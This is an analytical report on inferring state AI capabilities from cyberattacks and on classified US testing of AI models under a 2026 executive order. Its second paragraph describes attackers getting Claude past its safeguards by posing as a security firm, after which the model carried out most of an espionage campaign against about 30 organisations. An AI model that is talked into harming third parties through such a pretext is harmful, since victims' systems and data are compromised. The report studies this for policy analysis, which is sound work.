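Cyberattacks can provide direct evidence of a state's abilities, but an attack that uses AI need not involve a hidden model. The best-known example is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002.

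The group used Claude, a model available to ordinary customers, and got around its safeguards by pretending to be a cybersecurity firm testing defences. *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself.

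If Anthropic's attribution is right, the case shows that a state-linked group could get substantial help with espionage from a released model by lying to it. China may still have had a better model, since a state might use a commercial service for routine attacks and save its best tools for more valuable targets. Both the attribution and the estimate of Claude's share of the work come from Anthropic, and other researchers can't easily check them without its records.

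The known cases are not a representative sample either. Anthropic can see misuse only on its own service. Its September 2026 misuse report covers 37 tracked groups, according to the Malpedia malware catalogue. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines leave no records with an AI company, so counting the cases that companies disclose would overstate the importance of commercial models relative to open-weight ones.

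A breach of US intelligence systems shows how analysts can infer too much from the tools used in an attack. Hackers accessed unclassified information at the CIA and two other US intelligence bodies, probably with an AI tool called Artex. A Chinese engineer had released the tool publicly the previous July for cyber defence, and hackers adapted it. Ynet's *חשד למתקפת סייבר סינית על ה-CIA*, relaying the New York Times, reports that investigators did not yet know who was responsible. Two people familiar with the case said that early signs, including the tool's origin, pointed to China.

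The tool's origin is weak evidence of Chinese responsibility because anyone could use Artex, and researchers had linked it to dozens of attacks on companies around the world. Suppose Chinese state hackers would choose it for 30% of such operations and other hackers for 20%. An investigator who initially put the chance of Chinese responsibility at 50% would then raise it only to 60%. Even proof that China was responsible would not show a hidden capability, since the tool was public.

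To infer a hidden model from an attack, investigators would have to show that the attackers did something the best available models could not do. They could test this by trying to reproduce the attack with public models, strong scaffolding and fine-tuning. They would also have to rule out skilled human hackers, who broke into well-defended networks long before language models existed.

### Executive Order 14409 and classified test results

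A government may hold secret test results for a model that anyone can use. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs US agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA, in consultation with other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

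Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they don't have to share anything with the public.

The framework is also secret. The White House finalised it by early August, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the administration had still not released it by 13 October. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether they took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it.

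When a government classifies its test results, its silence about a model is much less informative. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous ability, and a government test would detect that ability 90% of the time. If the government always announced what it found, silence after a test would lower the chance to about 9%. If it announced only one in ten of its findings, silence would lower the chance only to about 48%. Outsiders who don't know whether the test took place learn even less from silence.

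The government may also understand a released model better than the public does, even if it has no stronger model of its own. Its testers can use classified tasks and methods that may reveal abilities public tests miss. An official who says a model is more dangerous than its published scores suggest could be right, but outsiders would have no way to check.

Classified tests are less vulnerable to contamination, because developers can't train their models on tasks they have never seen. Secrecy also withholds detailed results that could show attackers which methods work. The columnist in Semafor's *View* argues that the government has little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, but that advance knowledge of cyber abilities is strategically valuable and worth keeping private.

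The government could keep its methods secret and still publish some of the results. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls, under which the government has long published the thresholds for encryption and computing hardware while classifying its assessment methods. A similar rule for AI could list the abilities that trigger a review. If officials also named the models that reached each threshold, outsiders would get a lower bound on those models' capabilities without seeing the test questions. Foreign spies might use the names to decide which models to steal, but they can probably guess most of the names already.

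The order came as another source of public evidence was under threat. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results, and asked the White House to let it continue. The estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about eight months was based on CAISI's tests. Publication did not stop completely, since CAISI and its British counterpart took part in a published assessment of Kimi K3 that summer. According to the Congressional Research Service, earlier agreements that gave government testers access to OpenAI and Anthropic models did not require public results.

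The government's own knowledge also has gaps. Companies can decline to take part, and the 30-day review may be too short to find every risk. The America First Policy Institute notes that the access period applies to models a company plans to release, so a company could keep using a more capable one internally without giving the government access. The order lets developers ask whether a model under development qualifies, but it is unclear whether officials would test the model at that stage. The institute proposes that companies disclose any model that matches or beats their previous best on the classified benchmarks, whether or not they intend to release it.

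According to Defense One, the White House told developers in August that the testing programme would not include open-weight models. Outsiders can test these models, both Chinese and American, and measure how much fine-tuning adds to their capabilities. They can publish the results without any agency's approval.
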